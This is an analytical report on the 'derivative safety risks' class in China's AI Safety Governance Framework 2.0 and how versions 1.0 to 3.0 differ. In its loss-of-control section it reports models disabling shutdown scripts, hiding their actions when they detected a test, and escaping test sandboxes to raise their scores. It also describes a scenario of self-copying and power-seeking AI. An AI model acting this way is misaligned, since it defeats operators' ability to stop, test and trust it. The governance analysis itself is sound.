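# Derivative Risks from AI Applications in China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

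## The framework, its authors and its three classes of risk

Derivative safety risks are harms to society, the economy, the environment or ethics that follow from the wide use of artificial intelligence (AI). They can arise even when systems work as intended and nobody abuses them, because a reliable product can still put people out of work or strain the electricity supply. The term (应用衍生安全风险, "derivative safety risks from AI applications") comes from version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2025.

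China's binding AI rules have had a narrower focus than Framework 2.0. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace write that those rules have so far been driven mainly by control over politically sensitive content, with data privacy, discrimination and effects on labour playing a supplementary role. Framework 2.0 gives employment, energy use, education and human control over AI their own class, separate from technical faults and misuse. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, which replaced version 2.0 as the current edition and still has a derivative class.

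### The bodies behind Framework 2.0

TC260, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. It released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024, and SESEC, a European office in Beijing, reprinted it in English as *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). According to its introduction, that version was meant to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals on international AI policy that China put forward in 2023.

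TC260 published version 2.0 as well, but CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting. CNCERT/CC normally coordinates China's response to cyberattacks and other network incidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the project. Sheehan and Singer describe the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and place both TC260 and CNCERT/CC under it. The official CAC notice, translated in full in the Geopolitechs newsletter's *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes the same division of work and adds that AI institutions, research institutes and companies wrote the text jointly with CNCERT/CC.

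The acknowledgements name some of these participants. According to Sheehan and Singer, they include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading research laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Firms that build and sell large AI models therefore had a part in a document on the dangers of those models. The acknowledgements do not show how large that part was or who proposed a given passage, so they are no evidence that Alibaba or Huawei wanted or resisted the derivative class. They do suggest that the text reflects views common among Chinese regulators, academics and industry, which is also how Sheehan and Singer read it.

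Press accounts are often less precise about who wrote the framework. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, credits the drafting to "the Chinese government". That is not wrong, given the CAC's role, but a standards committee issued the framework, which matters for its legal force.

### Release and reasons for the update

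Version 2.0 was released on 15 September 2025 in Kunming, Yunnan province, at the main forum of National Cybersecurity Awareness Week (Jiang, 2025, *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*, China Daily). Version 1.0 came out during the same annual event a year earlier.

The drafters explain in their preface why they revised the framework after only a year, and *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) summarises their reasons. Advances in AI had gone "beyond expectation". High-performance reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, had sharply improved AI's capabilities. Developers had also released capable lightweight models as open source, which made AI easier to put into use. The forms and scale of the risks were changing quickly, as was people's understanding of them.

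Geopolitechs adds two developments in its own commentary: the shift from language models to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and progress on brain-computer interfaces.

Of the reasons in the preface, the spread of cheap open models bears most closely on derivative risks. These risks concern the combined effect of widespread use, and a low barrier to deployment puts AI into many more offices, schools and homes, whereas better reasoning makes a single system more capable. However, the drafters give mostly technological reasons and do not point to existing harms, such as a measured rise in unemployment or a power shortage already traced to AI.

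The framework's intended audience is uncertain. Sheehan and Singer think it is aimed chiefly at Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. They note that version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards, and that version 2.0 was released at a thoroughly domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly met the following week and China used those meetings to present a different AI initiative. The standards are the stronger evidence, since the release date may reflect scheduling more than strategy. However, TC260 issued an official English translation with the Chinese text, and in the CAC notice a CNCERT/CC official spoke of governance across borders and cooperation under multilateral mechanisms, so the document could be mainly diplomatic. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the derivative class is better evidence of what Chinese officials and experts worry about than it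 would be in a text written for foreign readers.

### Legal status

Framework 2.0 is not legally binding. In its notice, the CAC calls it a "technical document" of TC260, so it is neither a law nor a CAC regulation. A company that disregards it breaks no rule unless a law or mandatory standard covers the same conduct. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary guidance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also counts Framework 2.0 among non-binding initiatives, alongside a guide to generative AI from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN.

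In the interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News also introduces the newest edition, Framework 3.0, as a guiding document and not a mandatory law. So there is no real dispute about the framework's formal status, but commentators disagree about what regulators and standards bodies will build on it, and how soon.

### How the document is built

TC260's Framework 2.0 opens with governance principles. As Lin summarises them, regulators should be inclusive towards innovation but prudent, respond to risks with agility, combine technical safeguards with management, and cooperate internationally. Version 2.0 adds a principle on ensuring trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control over AI.

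The framework next classifies risks as inherent, application or derivative safety risks. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty in total. The drafters attached technical countermeasures (engineering responses) to these risks, and Sheehan and Singer see this pairing of specific risks with specific countermeasures as the core of the framework.

The pairings of risks and countermeasures vary a good deal in quality. To prevent AI from spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, the drafters want developers to keep sensitive material from those fields out of the training data, which is an instruction engineers can follow. For the risk that flaws in an open-source model pass into every product built on it, they ask only for stronger assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. A listed countermeasure is therefore weak evidence that anyone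 has a remedy, especially for harms that do not begin with an engineering fault.

The comprehensive governance measures are the policy responses. Geopolitechs lists legislation, ethics review, supply chain security, tracing of AI-generated content, evaluation systems and shared risk databases. TC260 also wants more public education about AI safety and complaint channels for the public. Sheehan and Singer single out the proposal for an AI safety assessment system, and note that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, in China as elsewhere. Ministries, courts, industry associations and schools are largely responsible for these measures, while developers and operators are responsible for most of the technical countermeasures.

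The framework follows its policy responses with safety guidelines for four stages of an AI system's life: research and development, deployment, operation, and use. In version 1.0, TC260 had grouped its guidelines by audience, with separate advice for developers, service providers and users. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures in the new arrangement. During development, for instance, a team should be able to return to an earlier version of a model. Before deployment it should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities, and in operation the provider should keep logs and watermark what the system generates. Users should avoid entering sensitive data or relying too much on the system. The advice on overreliance overlaps with the derivative class of risks, because the drafters also worry about what dependence on AI does to learning and creativity across society.

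The document ends with appendices. One of them, on trustworthy AI, begins with human control and states that people should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages of an AI system. Version 2.0 also added a scheme that grades risks on five levels.

### The three classes and their borders

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens its chapter on risks with a short account of the three classes, tying each to a different view of what AI is. This wording is a year newer than version 2.0, but the division is the same.

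Inherent safety risks come from defects in the models, algorithms, data and computing facilities that make up AI as an information technology. For example, a model may output fabricated facts, an attacker may have poisoned its training data, or a chip may contain a hidden flaw.

Application safety risks arise when people use AI wrongly, carelessly or maliciously. For example, a fraudster might use it to imitate a relative's face and voice on a video call.

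TC260 explains the derivative class by describing AI as a science that simulates, extends and expands human intelligence. Such a technology affects the structure of society, the natural environment, culture and ethical norms, and TC260 adds that it might escape human control. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the class in version 2.0 as the broader social and environmental effects of large-scale AI adoption.

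A driverless taxi can illustrate the difference between the three classes, though the example is invented and not TC260's. If the taxi speeds because its software misreads a speed-limit sign, that is an inherent risk, because the fault is in the software. If the software works correctly but an attacker takes control of the taxi and steers it into a crowd, that is an application risk, because the harm comes from what a person does with the vehicle. If a company runs ten thousand safe and properly guarded taxis in one city and the city's taxi drivers lose their jobs, that is a derivative risk, which inspecting a single taxi would not reveal and the manufacturer could not remove with a software update.

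A risk that involves an attacker can still be inherent to the technology. If somebody puts stickers on a road sign to deceive the taxi's camera, the attack succeeds because of a weakness in the model. TC260 lists attacks that feed a model misleading input among the inherent risks. The first two classes thus differ in whether the weakness is in the technology or in the way people use it.

Not every harm to society counts as a derivative risk, which can arise without anyone misusing AI. In Lin's summary of Framework 2.0, "broader societal risks" means disinformation, help for criminals and the possible use of AI in weapons. These normally begin with someone misusing AI, which makes them application risks under TC260's definition.

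Some problems, such as bias, appear in more than one class of risk. A hiring program that ranks women lower because of skewed training data has an inherent defect, and its developer can look for the cause in the data. SESEC also lists the amplification of bias among the derivative risks of version 2.0. The two entries are compatible if the first concerns a faulty system and the second concerns the effect on society when many employers rely on systems with similar faults.

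Loss of control is harder to classify. In Framework 3.0, TC260 treats a model that refuses a user's instructions, deceives its evaluators or obtains computer permissions without authorisation as an inherent risk, under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations. It treats the possibility that AI as a whole escapes human control as a derivative risk. But that loss of control might well begin with such behaviour in a single system, without any wide use of AI. It fits the description of derivative risks as effects of mass adoption less well than unemployment or electricity demand does, and TC260 seems to have put it in that class more because of the size of the possible harm than because of how the harm would come about.

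## What the class contains, risk by risk

The derivative risks in version 2.0 fall into two groups. The first concerns society and the environment, and covers employment and the supply of electricity, land and water. The second concerns ethics, and ranges from bias and weaker learning to an AI that becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, summarized the class for CCTV News as covering employment and ethics. The wording here comes from Jiang and from Sheehan and Singer, who quote the class most fully in English, though their translations differ slightly.

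Commentators on version 2.0 report specific engineering countermeasures for only one derivative risk, loss of control. The other measures they describe are general, such as ethics review, public education and advice to users, so linking any of them to a particular derivative risk is partly inference. The official text may pair the other risks with countermeasures too.

### Employment

Framework 2.0 starts with the economy as a whole, in a passage Jiang quotes: "AI is accelerating major adjustments in the forces and relations of production". In Marxist terms, the forces of production are the tools, knowledge and labour a society uses to produce things, and the relations of production are the arrangements of ownership and employment around them. As AI spreads, capital, technology and data become more important to the economy and labour less so, which leads to "a marked decline in demand for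 traditional labor".

Jiang introduces this as a consequence of AI misuse, which is misleading, since the quoted passage does not mention misuse.

The argument moves quickly from the value of labour to the demand for it. Workers' share of national income can fall while the number of jobs holds steady, and a drop in demand for "traditional" labour doesn't show how many new jobs will appear. 李 and 罗 (2026) studied how well employment in China can adapt to AI in *智能时代的就业生态韧性建构*, using 405 questionnaires from several industries and 40 interviews with policymakers, practitioners and academics. They concluded that AI breaks up traditional jobs but also makes new forms of work possible. They saw poor adaptation as the main problem, with structural unemployment getting worse and workers not acquiring new skills fast enough. Questionnaires and interviews on this scale are better evidence of how people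 experience the change than of whether total employment is rising or falling. Still, the study suggests that the harm depends on the speed of adjustment as well as the fall in demand.

Demand for labour can also fall without layoffs. In *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, the Boston University researchers 王 and 吴 (2026) point out that a growing company may hire fewer people, which leaves young workers with fewer entry-level posts in which to gain experience. Each company may have sound business reasons for using less labour, but when many do so at once, the whole economy comes under pressure. This argument comes from an opinion article and is not a measurement, but it explains better than the drafters' own wording why job losses belong in a class about wide use. 王 and 吴 add that if profits grow faster than total wages, pension funds that depend on payroll contributions will be short of money.

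*先立后破，为人工智能应用破局营造可控边界* (刘, 2026), an editorial for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, argues that fear of AI replacing workers rests mostly on speculation. Its main example is software, where programmers took up AI early and became more productive without large-scale job losses. But one industry is a narrow basis for a general claim, and the example does not answer the point about hiring, because new graduates can fail to find jobs even while employed programmers keep theirs and become more productive.

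Engineering measures can do little here, because a developer cannot adjust a model so that its customers employ more people. The remedies have to come from labour and social policy, and the general measures reported from version 2.0 do not discuss them. By late October 2026 the General Office of China's State Council had issued guidance on employment-friendly AI. 刘 summarises it as 18 tasks in six areas, including job creation and digital skills, but does not connect it to the framework.

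For comparison, 王 and 吴 suggest a special social security levy on companies that replace workers with AI on a large scale. They would base it on changes in profits, value added and total wages, and spend the money on unemployment benefits, training and pensions. They admit that the idea needs more study.

### Electricity, land and water

Framework 2.0 attributes the strain on resources partly to what Jiang translates as "disorderly construction of computing infrastructure". This construction speeds up consumption of electricity, land and water, which upsets the balance of supply and demand and makes low-carbon development harder.

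The word "disorderly" implies that poor planning is much of the problem. Better siting would help if data centres are being built where the grid is weak or water is scarce, but even a well-sited data centre needs power and land. The concern is shared outside China. The World Economic Forum's *Building Resilient and Scalable AI Value Chains* (2026) also traces systemic risks to poorly coordinated expansion across energy, water, minerals and land.

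Overbuilding is another form of disorderly construction. Wang and Wu cite Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of China's central bank, who warned in 2026 that large investments were flowing into data centres although nobody knew how much computing power future models and applications would need. Zhou was talking about financial risk, but a half-empty data centre also takes up land and grid capacity that others could have used.

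王 and 吴 also consider who bears the burden of data centres. They cite a Reuters report of 142 protests against data centres across 42 US states in July 2026, and recommend that developers negotiate with local communities over public facilities, help with household bills, local hiring and training, then publish what they have done. These recommendations are more concrete than the general aim of green, low-carbon development. Commentators report no power limit, water limit or siting rule in version 2.0.

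The resource risk only partly fits the name of the class. Much of the consumption comes from building data centres and training models, so some of the damage occurs before anyone uses an application.

### Bias and unequal access

The class covers the amplification of bias and also appears to cover the gap between people who have AI and people who do not, although SESEC's summary does not mention the gap.

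When most employers in an industry buy the same biased hiring system, an applicant it wrongly marks down may be rejected everywhere they apply, even if the system's error rate looks tolerable in a test. A developer's checks on the product would not reveal that cumulative effect. Finding it would require comparing outcomes across employers, and none of the reported measures assigns that task to anyone.

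Unequal access has nearly the opposite cause, which is too little AI. A region with poor schools and slow networks may fall further behind as other regions adopt AI tutors and medical tools. A policy of slower adoption would limit the spread of biased systems but could leave poorer regions further behind. Rapid adoption in those regions, however, could bring in systems trained mainly on data from elsewhere.

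### Learning, creativity and research ethics

Sheehan and Singer quote a warning that reliance on AI tools could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". The reasoning seems to be that people who hand a task to a machine stop practising it and gradually lose the skill. If enough students and scientists do this, a country has fewer people who can produce new ideas or notice when the machine is wrong.

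The AI industry's practices could also harm creative work. In *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety and the future of work, machine-learning researchers accuse the major developers of exploiting resources, "breeding mediocrity in creative labor" and monopolising innovation. They propose collective licensing, under which developers would pay for training data. If they are right, asking users to rely less on AI would address only part of the problem, because writers who don't use AI could still lose income to it.

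According to Geopolitechs, the framework advises users against overuse, but this advice is too general for a teacher or student to know when use becomes overuse. For critical jobs, 王 and 吴 make the more practical suggestion that employers keep up manual training and emergency drills so that staff can still take over from an AI system. Schools could similarly have pupils do some work without AI, though that would protect only the skills the school chose to practise.

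The drafters also worry about research ethics in biology and genetics. According to Sheehan and Singer, they fear that AI makes biological information more widely accessible. Someone with little training could then attempt genetic work that once required a laboratory and experienced colleagues. This risk differs from the spread of biological weapons knowledge, which version 2.0 places outside the derivative class, because a researcher can cross an ethical line without meaning to hurt anyone.

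Ethics review, one of the framework's policy responses, suits this risk better than most of the general measures suit theirs, because universities and hospitals already have committees that can approve or stop a study. But those committees mainly oversee people inside institutions, and wider access matters most for people outside them, whom a committee may never hear about.

### Emotional dependence and the social order

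The framework warns, in Jiang's translation, that "AI products built on human-like interaction can lead users to form emotional dependence". This dependence shapes how users behave, which creates social and ethical risks. Sheehan and Singer mention emotional dependence in the same sentence as research ethics, but the two have little in common, and Jiang quotes it as a separate warning.

This chain begins with a product's design. A companion chatbot can make one lonely person dependent on it without being widely adopted. In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists emotional dependence on companion and care robots, and manipulation by them, as application risks. The same kind of harm can therefore fall into different classes, depending on whether the concern is one user's welfare or the behaviour of a whole population.

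Emotional dependence is also among the easier derivative risks to counter with specific measures, because it results from how the product is designed. A provider can remind users that they are talking to a machine, or stop a chatbot from pleading with them to stay. Commentators do not mention such instructions in version 2.0, but China has separate rules on human-like AI services.

The warning about the social order is much vaguer. It starts from almost the same point as the passage on employment, with changes in the tools and relations of production restructuring traditional industries. Here, though, the feared result is that AI ends up "upending conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education", in Jiang's translation. This again follows a Marxist pattern, in which economic change comes before changes in ideas.

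The quoted passage does not explain which views will change, in what direction, or why that would be harmful. Parents might think less of rote learning because an AI tutor offers something better, and many people would welcome that change. The link to childbirth is especially unclear. Young adults with insecure jobs might put off having children, or some might prefer an AI companion to a partner, but these are guesses at what the drafters had in mind. Sheehan and Singer note that Chinese leaders hope AI will help the country cope with its ageing population. Those leaders would have particular reason to worry if AI also discouraged people from having children.

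Commentators report no countermeasure for this risk, and an engineering one is hard to imagine. Even a policy response would first require deciding which changes in outlook the government should resist, and the quoted wording contains no test for that.

### Self-awareness and loss of control

Framework 2.0 also says "it cannot be excluded" that AI will make sudden leaps in intelligence in the future. It might then acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, with the risk of "vying with humanity for control".

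Self-awareness is the weakest step in this chain, because the other steps do not depend on it. Software can copy itself without awareness, as computer viruses have done for decades, and an AI agent might gather computing power because that helps it finish a task. TC260's account of inherent risks in Framework 3.0 supports this reading. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue their work, and of others that hid what they had done once they detected a test. Some models broke out of isolated test environments and into outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes this behaviour to the pursuit of a task or goal and does not suggest that the models were conscious.

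According to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a report from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. The term can mean that a machine no longer operates according to set rules or human wishes, or that people have lost the ability to direct and manage it. A model that disables its shutdown script is an example of the first meaning. The second could happen slowly, even if every system still follows its instructions, if people hand over so many decisions that nobody remembers how to make them.

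Here the drafters do propose specific measures that engineers can build and test. Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters suggest "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker would presumably halt a system automatically when it crosses some limit, while one-click control would let an operator stop it with a single command.

Neither would be enough in the scenario the drafters describe. A stop button on one server does not stop a copy running on another, and the reports of disabled shutdown scripts suggest that developers must keep the mechanism out of the model's reach. Such switches would be more useful earlier, when an agent has begun to exceed its permissions but still runs on machines its operator controls.

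The appendix requires that people keep the final decision, but this is closer to a general aim, because much depends on what the person does before approving an action. 王 and 吴, writing about AI in critical jobs generally, argue that clicking "confirm" on a screen is not a real review. They want qualified staff who can judge independently, take over at any time and bear responsibility for the result.

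### Whether the class holds together

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, makes the best case for the grouping in a commentary that Jiang summarises. Earlier discussion of AI safety dealt with familiar topics such as harmful content. In Wang's view, the new section extends AI safety governance to social structures, scientific activity and humanity's long-term survival, to protect national security, social stability and the continuity of humankind. On this account, the risks belong together because they threaten society as a whole rather than a particular user or victim.

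Some Chinese academic work uses a similar grouping. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, written at the Central Party School before version 2.0 came out, 翁 (2025) treats energy consumption, "ethical debt" and social breakdown as risks that one generation can pass to the next, and wants institutions that interrupt this transmission. The grouping makes sense if the important question is whether later generations can undo the damage, because both an exhausted water supply and a permanent loss of human control would be hard to undo.

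The slow form of loss of control also fits well in a class about wide use, though this argument is the report's analysis and not a claim by the drafters. If banks, courts and ministries each delegate a little more to AI every year, people may end up unable to run those institutions themselves, even if every decision is lawful and sensible. Job losses build up in the same way. The slow form is also connected to the warning about weaker learning, since people who no longer practise a skill cannot take the work back from a machine.

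The case against grouping these risks together is that their causes differ, since job losses require wide use of AI and a sudden loss of control does not. 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, trace the risks of large language models to either the model's internal complexity or its interaction with the outside world, so they use only two classes, inherent and application. Under their scheme, a model that resists shutdown would probably count as an inherent risk. The scheme is tidier, but it has no obvious place for a shortage of entry-level jobs, and it covers only language models. The difference in causes is a good reason to move sudden loss of control out of the derivative class, but not to abolish the class.

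The risks also differ in how soon they might occur. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it judged it unlikely in the near term. By contrast, companies can reduce hiring now, and data centres already use electricity. An official who gave all these risks the same priority would either treat a remote possibility as urgent or delay action on current problems.

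Different people also have to act on them. 王 and 吴 want governments to deal with technical safety and worker protection together, but treat them as separate problems. The first concerns whether a system operates safely, and the second concerns who gains and who loses from the technology. 王 and 吴 cite a commitment that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It provides for internal controls, outside audits and board supervision, mainly against risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and does not deal with jobs or income. Such an audit might catch a model that deceives its testers, but it would not help a graduate find work. *Position* also makes a good case for including work in AI safety, but that does not justify putting work in the same class as a machine takeover.

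On balance, the class works as a list of harms to society that no single product developer can deal with alone, but those harms do not share one kind of cause. Moving sudden loss of control to the inherent risks and keeping the slow form here would make the class more coherent. The mismatch would do little practical damage if regulators assessed each risk separately. The framework's grading scheme would help them do so, because its criteria include a system's level of intelligence as well as its scale of use. A very capable model with few users could therefore receive a high grade even if it has displaced no workers and uses little electricity.

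## How new the class is: versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 compared

Commentators disagree about whether the derivative class was new in Framework 2.0 or already existed in version 1.0. Jiang reports that it appeared in version 2.0 "for the first time". Wen Yuheng similarly told CCTV News that version 1.0 concentrated on inherent and application risks, version 2.0 went on to derivative risks such as those to employment and ethics, and version 3.0 pays more attention to AI agents. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, however, version 1.0 already had inherent, application and derivative risks, and version 2.0 only made the categories "more granular" and the examples more specific.

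The phrase "refining and optimizing risk categories" in the CAC's notice on version 2.0 could mean a new class or a finer division of old ones. The text of version 1.0 is more helpful for deciding between these readings.

### Two classes in version 1.0

The contents page of version 1.0, in the English text that SESEC reprinted, lists only two classes, "AI's inherent safety risks" and "Safety risks in AI applications". The chapter on technical countermeasures has the same two divisions, and one of the governance principles commits the drafters to identifying risks "from two perspectives: the technology itself and its application". The corresponding principle in version 3.0 has three parts, which cover risks inherent in the technology, risks from applying it, and risks that derive and spread from it. Jiang and Wen are therefore right about the document's structure, and Geopolitechs is wrong.

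The mistake probably arose because Geopolitechs, writing about the release of version 2.0, applied the new categories to version 1.0. Its examples of version 1.0's supposed derivative risks are job displacement, the electricity use of data centres, students' loss of creativity, and self-aware AI, but only self-aware AI appears in that version's chapter on risks. The newsletter also lists flaws in chips and software as application risks of version 1.0, whereas TC260 had classed them as inherent risks.

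Version 1.0 already divided application risks into four groups (cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical), so Wen is slightly wrong to present ethics as something the drafters took up in version 2.0. The English excerpts of his interview, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), also merge two classes of risk that he kept apart in Chinese. In the excerpts, version 1.0 deals with "the inherent risks of both AI and the application of the technology".

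### What the ethical risks of version 1.0 covered

The group of ethical risks had three entries and filled about a page. The entry on discrimination described AI that collects information about people's behaviour, personality, and social and economic status, then sorts them into groups for unequal treatment. TC260 called the resulting discrimination "systematical and structural", and added that the "intelligence divide" between regions would widen. The other two entries were about the traditional social order and an AI that people can no longer control.

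The table compares the derivative risks that Jiang and Sheehan and Singer report from version 2.0 with the chapter on risks in version 1.0.

| Derivative risk in version 2.0 | Closest passage in version 1.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and unequal access | Structural discrimination; regional "intelligence divide" | Already there |
| Challenge to the social order | Almost the same sentence | Already there |
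| Self-awareness and loss of control | The same sequence of steps, without a sudden leap | Expanded |
| Falling demand for labour | A mention of changing views on employment | Expanded, with a new argument |
| Strain on electricity, land and water | None | New |
| Weaker learning, research and creativity | A mention of changing views on education | New |
| Research ethics in biology and genetics | None; only misuse for weapons | New |
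| Emotional dependence | None | New |

Some passages in version 1.0 look closer to the new entries than they are. TC260 warned of "malicious consumption of computing resources", meaning attacks that waste a system's computing power, not data centres straining the grid. The entry on "traditional economic and social security risks" is about malfunctions rather than jobs. A model's wrong decision in a field such as finance, energy or transport could injure people or damage property. The warning closest to emotional dependence concerns "information cocoons", in which personalised services show people ever more of what they already like, whether or not they feel attached to the software.

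### From views on employment to demand for labour

Employment is the clearest example of how much a short mention could grow. In the risk chapter of version 1.0, TC260 mentions it only in the sentence on the social order, where AI changes the tools and relations of production, rebuilds traditional industries and ends up "transforming traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". This claim is about attitudes to work rather than the number of jobs, and TC260 did not say how it expected those attitudes to change.

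The 2.0 passage on the falling value of labour is an economic claim. Unlike the sentence in version 1.0, it gives a direction and a mechanism, and data on wages and vacancies could support or contradict it. Both passages use the Marxist vocabulary of production, so the later one may have developed from the earlier, but a reader of version 1.0 could not have inferred that TC260 expected demand for workers to fall.

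Version 2.0 also keeps the older sentence. Jiang's translation has "childbirth" where the English of version 1.0 has "fertility", but both probably translate the same Chinese word. In the English of version 1.0, the development of AI "may lead to" the changes, while Jiang's translation puts them in the present tense. The drafters may have become more confident, but a difference between two translations is weak evidence of that.

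### The sentence on loss of control

The description of loss of control changed less between versions 1.0 and 2.0 than its prominence in commentary on version 2.0 would suggest. Both versions describe the same steps in the same order, from acquiring outside resources to competing with humans for control. Version 1.0 referred only to the "fast development" of AI, while version 2.0 adds a possible trigger, a sudden leap in intelligence that nobody expected. Such a leap would make the scenario harder to manage because it would leave less time to notice the early steps and react.

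Sheehan and Singer nevertheless see, with good reason, growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0. This concern appears mainly outside the derivative class, in the new principle on preventing loss of control, the appendix on trustworthy AI, and the proposals for circuit breakers and one-click control.

The earlier remedies were much weaker. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has just two countermeasures for ethical risks. The first is that developers and providers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and other characteristics. The second is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. The measure on discrimination directly addresses one of the three ethical risks. Emergency controls might help if an operator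 loses control of a system, but TC260 prescribed them only for key sectors and did not explain what they should do. Neither measure addresses changes in the social order, so version 1.0 already lacked an engineering answer to that risk.

### Whether the regrouping matters

Wang Yingchun and Hong Yanqing both regard version 2.0 as a substantial change, for different reasons. Wang, whose commentary appeared on the CAC's website, calls it a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He argues that the aim has shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In his view, the derivative class also takes AI safety beyond older topics such as "cognitive confrontation".

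The three areas that Wang says version 2.0 adds (social structures, scientific activity and human survival) were not equally new. Version 1.0 already covered social structures, through discrimination and the social order, and at least implicitly covered human survival, through an AI that seizes control. It listed ethical risks directly after a group of cognitive risks that included "cognitive warfare", so TC260 had already gone beyond that topic in 2024. Wang's description fits scientific activity best, because the warnings about research capacity and research ethics have no real predecessor in version 1.0.

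His argument is stronger as a claim about the rank of these harms than about their subject matter. Version 1.0 listed them as the last of four groups within the application class, so a drafter could have covered "application risks" with tests for deepfakes and data leaks and left out social effects. Version 2.0 makes these harms a separate class, alongside technical faults and misuse, so anyone who designs a standard or an assessment around the three classes has to decide what to do about them.

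Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist at the Beijing Institute of Technology, emphasises extreme risks. He says the new principle on trustworthy applications and loss of control should keep the evolution of AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. He also sees version 2.0 as a move towards international practice. He cites the labelling and tracing of AI-generated content, which he compares with American and European approaches to synthetic media, and the use of deepfake detection for government information and court evidence.

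TC260 could have added the principle, the appendix and the labelling measures without adding a derivative class to the existing two classes of risk. Hong's commentary is good evidence that version 2.0 gives human control more weight than version 1.0 did, but it gives little reason to think that the new heading caused this change. Wang's commentary is relevant to the heading, but the CAC guided the drafting and then published his praise of the result. His commentary is therefore better evidence of how the regulator wanted people to read the change than of how an outsider would judge it.

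The counterargument is that much of the class is old text under a new heading. The sentence on the social order is nearly unchanged, the one on loss of control keeps all its steps, and the material on bias and regional gaps also appeared in version 1.0. Observers had noticed the more extreme risks in that version too. In 2024 the newsletter AI Safety in China credited it with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks", meaning risks from the most capable systems. On this view, Geopolitechs was wrong about the headings but partly right about the content, because version 1.0 contained the beginnings of a derivative class without the name.

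That argument holds for roughly half the entries, but it leaves out a fault in version 1.0 that the regrouping fixed. In that version, TC260 opened the chapter on risks by tracing them to "inherent technical flaws as well as misuse, abuse, and malicious use of AI". But people's views on having children can change without any flaw or misuse, and ordinary sales of a good product can widen the gap between rich and poor regions. The ethical risks were therefore in a class whose definition did not cover them. Giving these risks their own class also gave the drafters an obvious place for unemployment and the strain on power and water, which would have fitted the old application class just as badly. The new heading may therefore have made it easier to add new content, although nothing in the CAC's notice shows whether the heading or the content came first.

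### Changes in version 3.0

CNCERT/CC organised the work on version 2.0, but a different group of institutions worked on version 3.0. Xinhua reports that TC260 brought this group together, again under the CAC's guidance, and that it included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre. The drafters updated the risk classification but kept the sequence of classifying risks, finding technical responses and adding governance measures.

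TC260 also renamed the class 人工智能衍生安全风险, derivative safety risks from AI, dropping the word for "application" (应用) from the 2.0 name. The new name better fits harms that do not depend on wide use, such as the resources consumed in training or a sudden loss of control. But TC260 does not explain the change in the preface, and it may simply have wanted consistency, since the headings of all three classes now begin with 人工智能 ("AI").

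The English contents page translates the new name as "secondary" in the chapter on risks ("Secondary safety risks from AI") and as "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures ("Safeguards against derivative safety risks"). Both Chinese headings use 衍生, so the difference is a translation slip and the two English terms refer to the same kind of risk. "Secondary" is the worse translation because an English reader could take it to mean less important.

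TC260's new definition of the class first lists effects on social structure, ecology, culture and ethics, then adds that AI "may even" (甚至可能) escape human control, which marks loss of control as the extreme case. The definition does not require AI to be in wide use. Because it names areas of life rather than individual harms, the wording alone does not show whether a particular entry from version 2.0, such as falling demand for labour, still belongs to the class.

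Related risks also appear in the other classes. TC260 lists emotional dependence on care and companion robots as an application risk, in a new group on embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world). The same entry covers users who mistake a humanlike machine for a person, machines that cross bodily boundaries, and accidents for which nobody is clearly responsible. Because the entry concerns robots, it does not by itself move dependence on chatbots out of the derivative class.

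Risks to human control over AI now appear in all three classes. The inherent risk of unexpected model behaviour now includes acquiring outside resources without permission, which was the first step in the loss-of-control sentence in both earlier versions. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes it harder to direct or interrupt a system and to trust the results of safety tests. The application risks include an agent that, while pursuing a legitimate task, forms the intention to attack a computer network and carries out the attack by itself. AI escaping human control remains a derivative risk.

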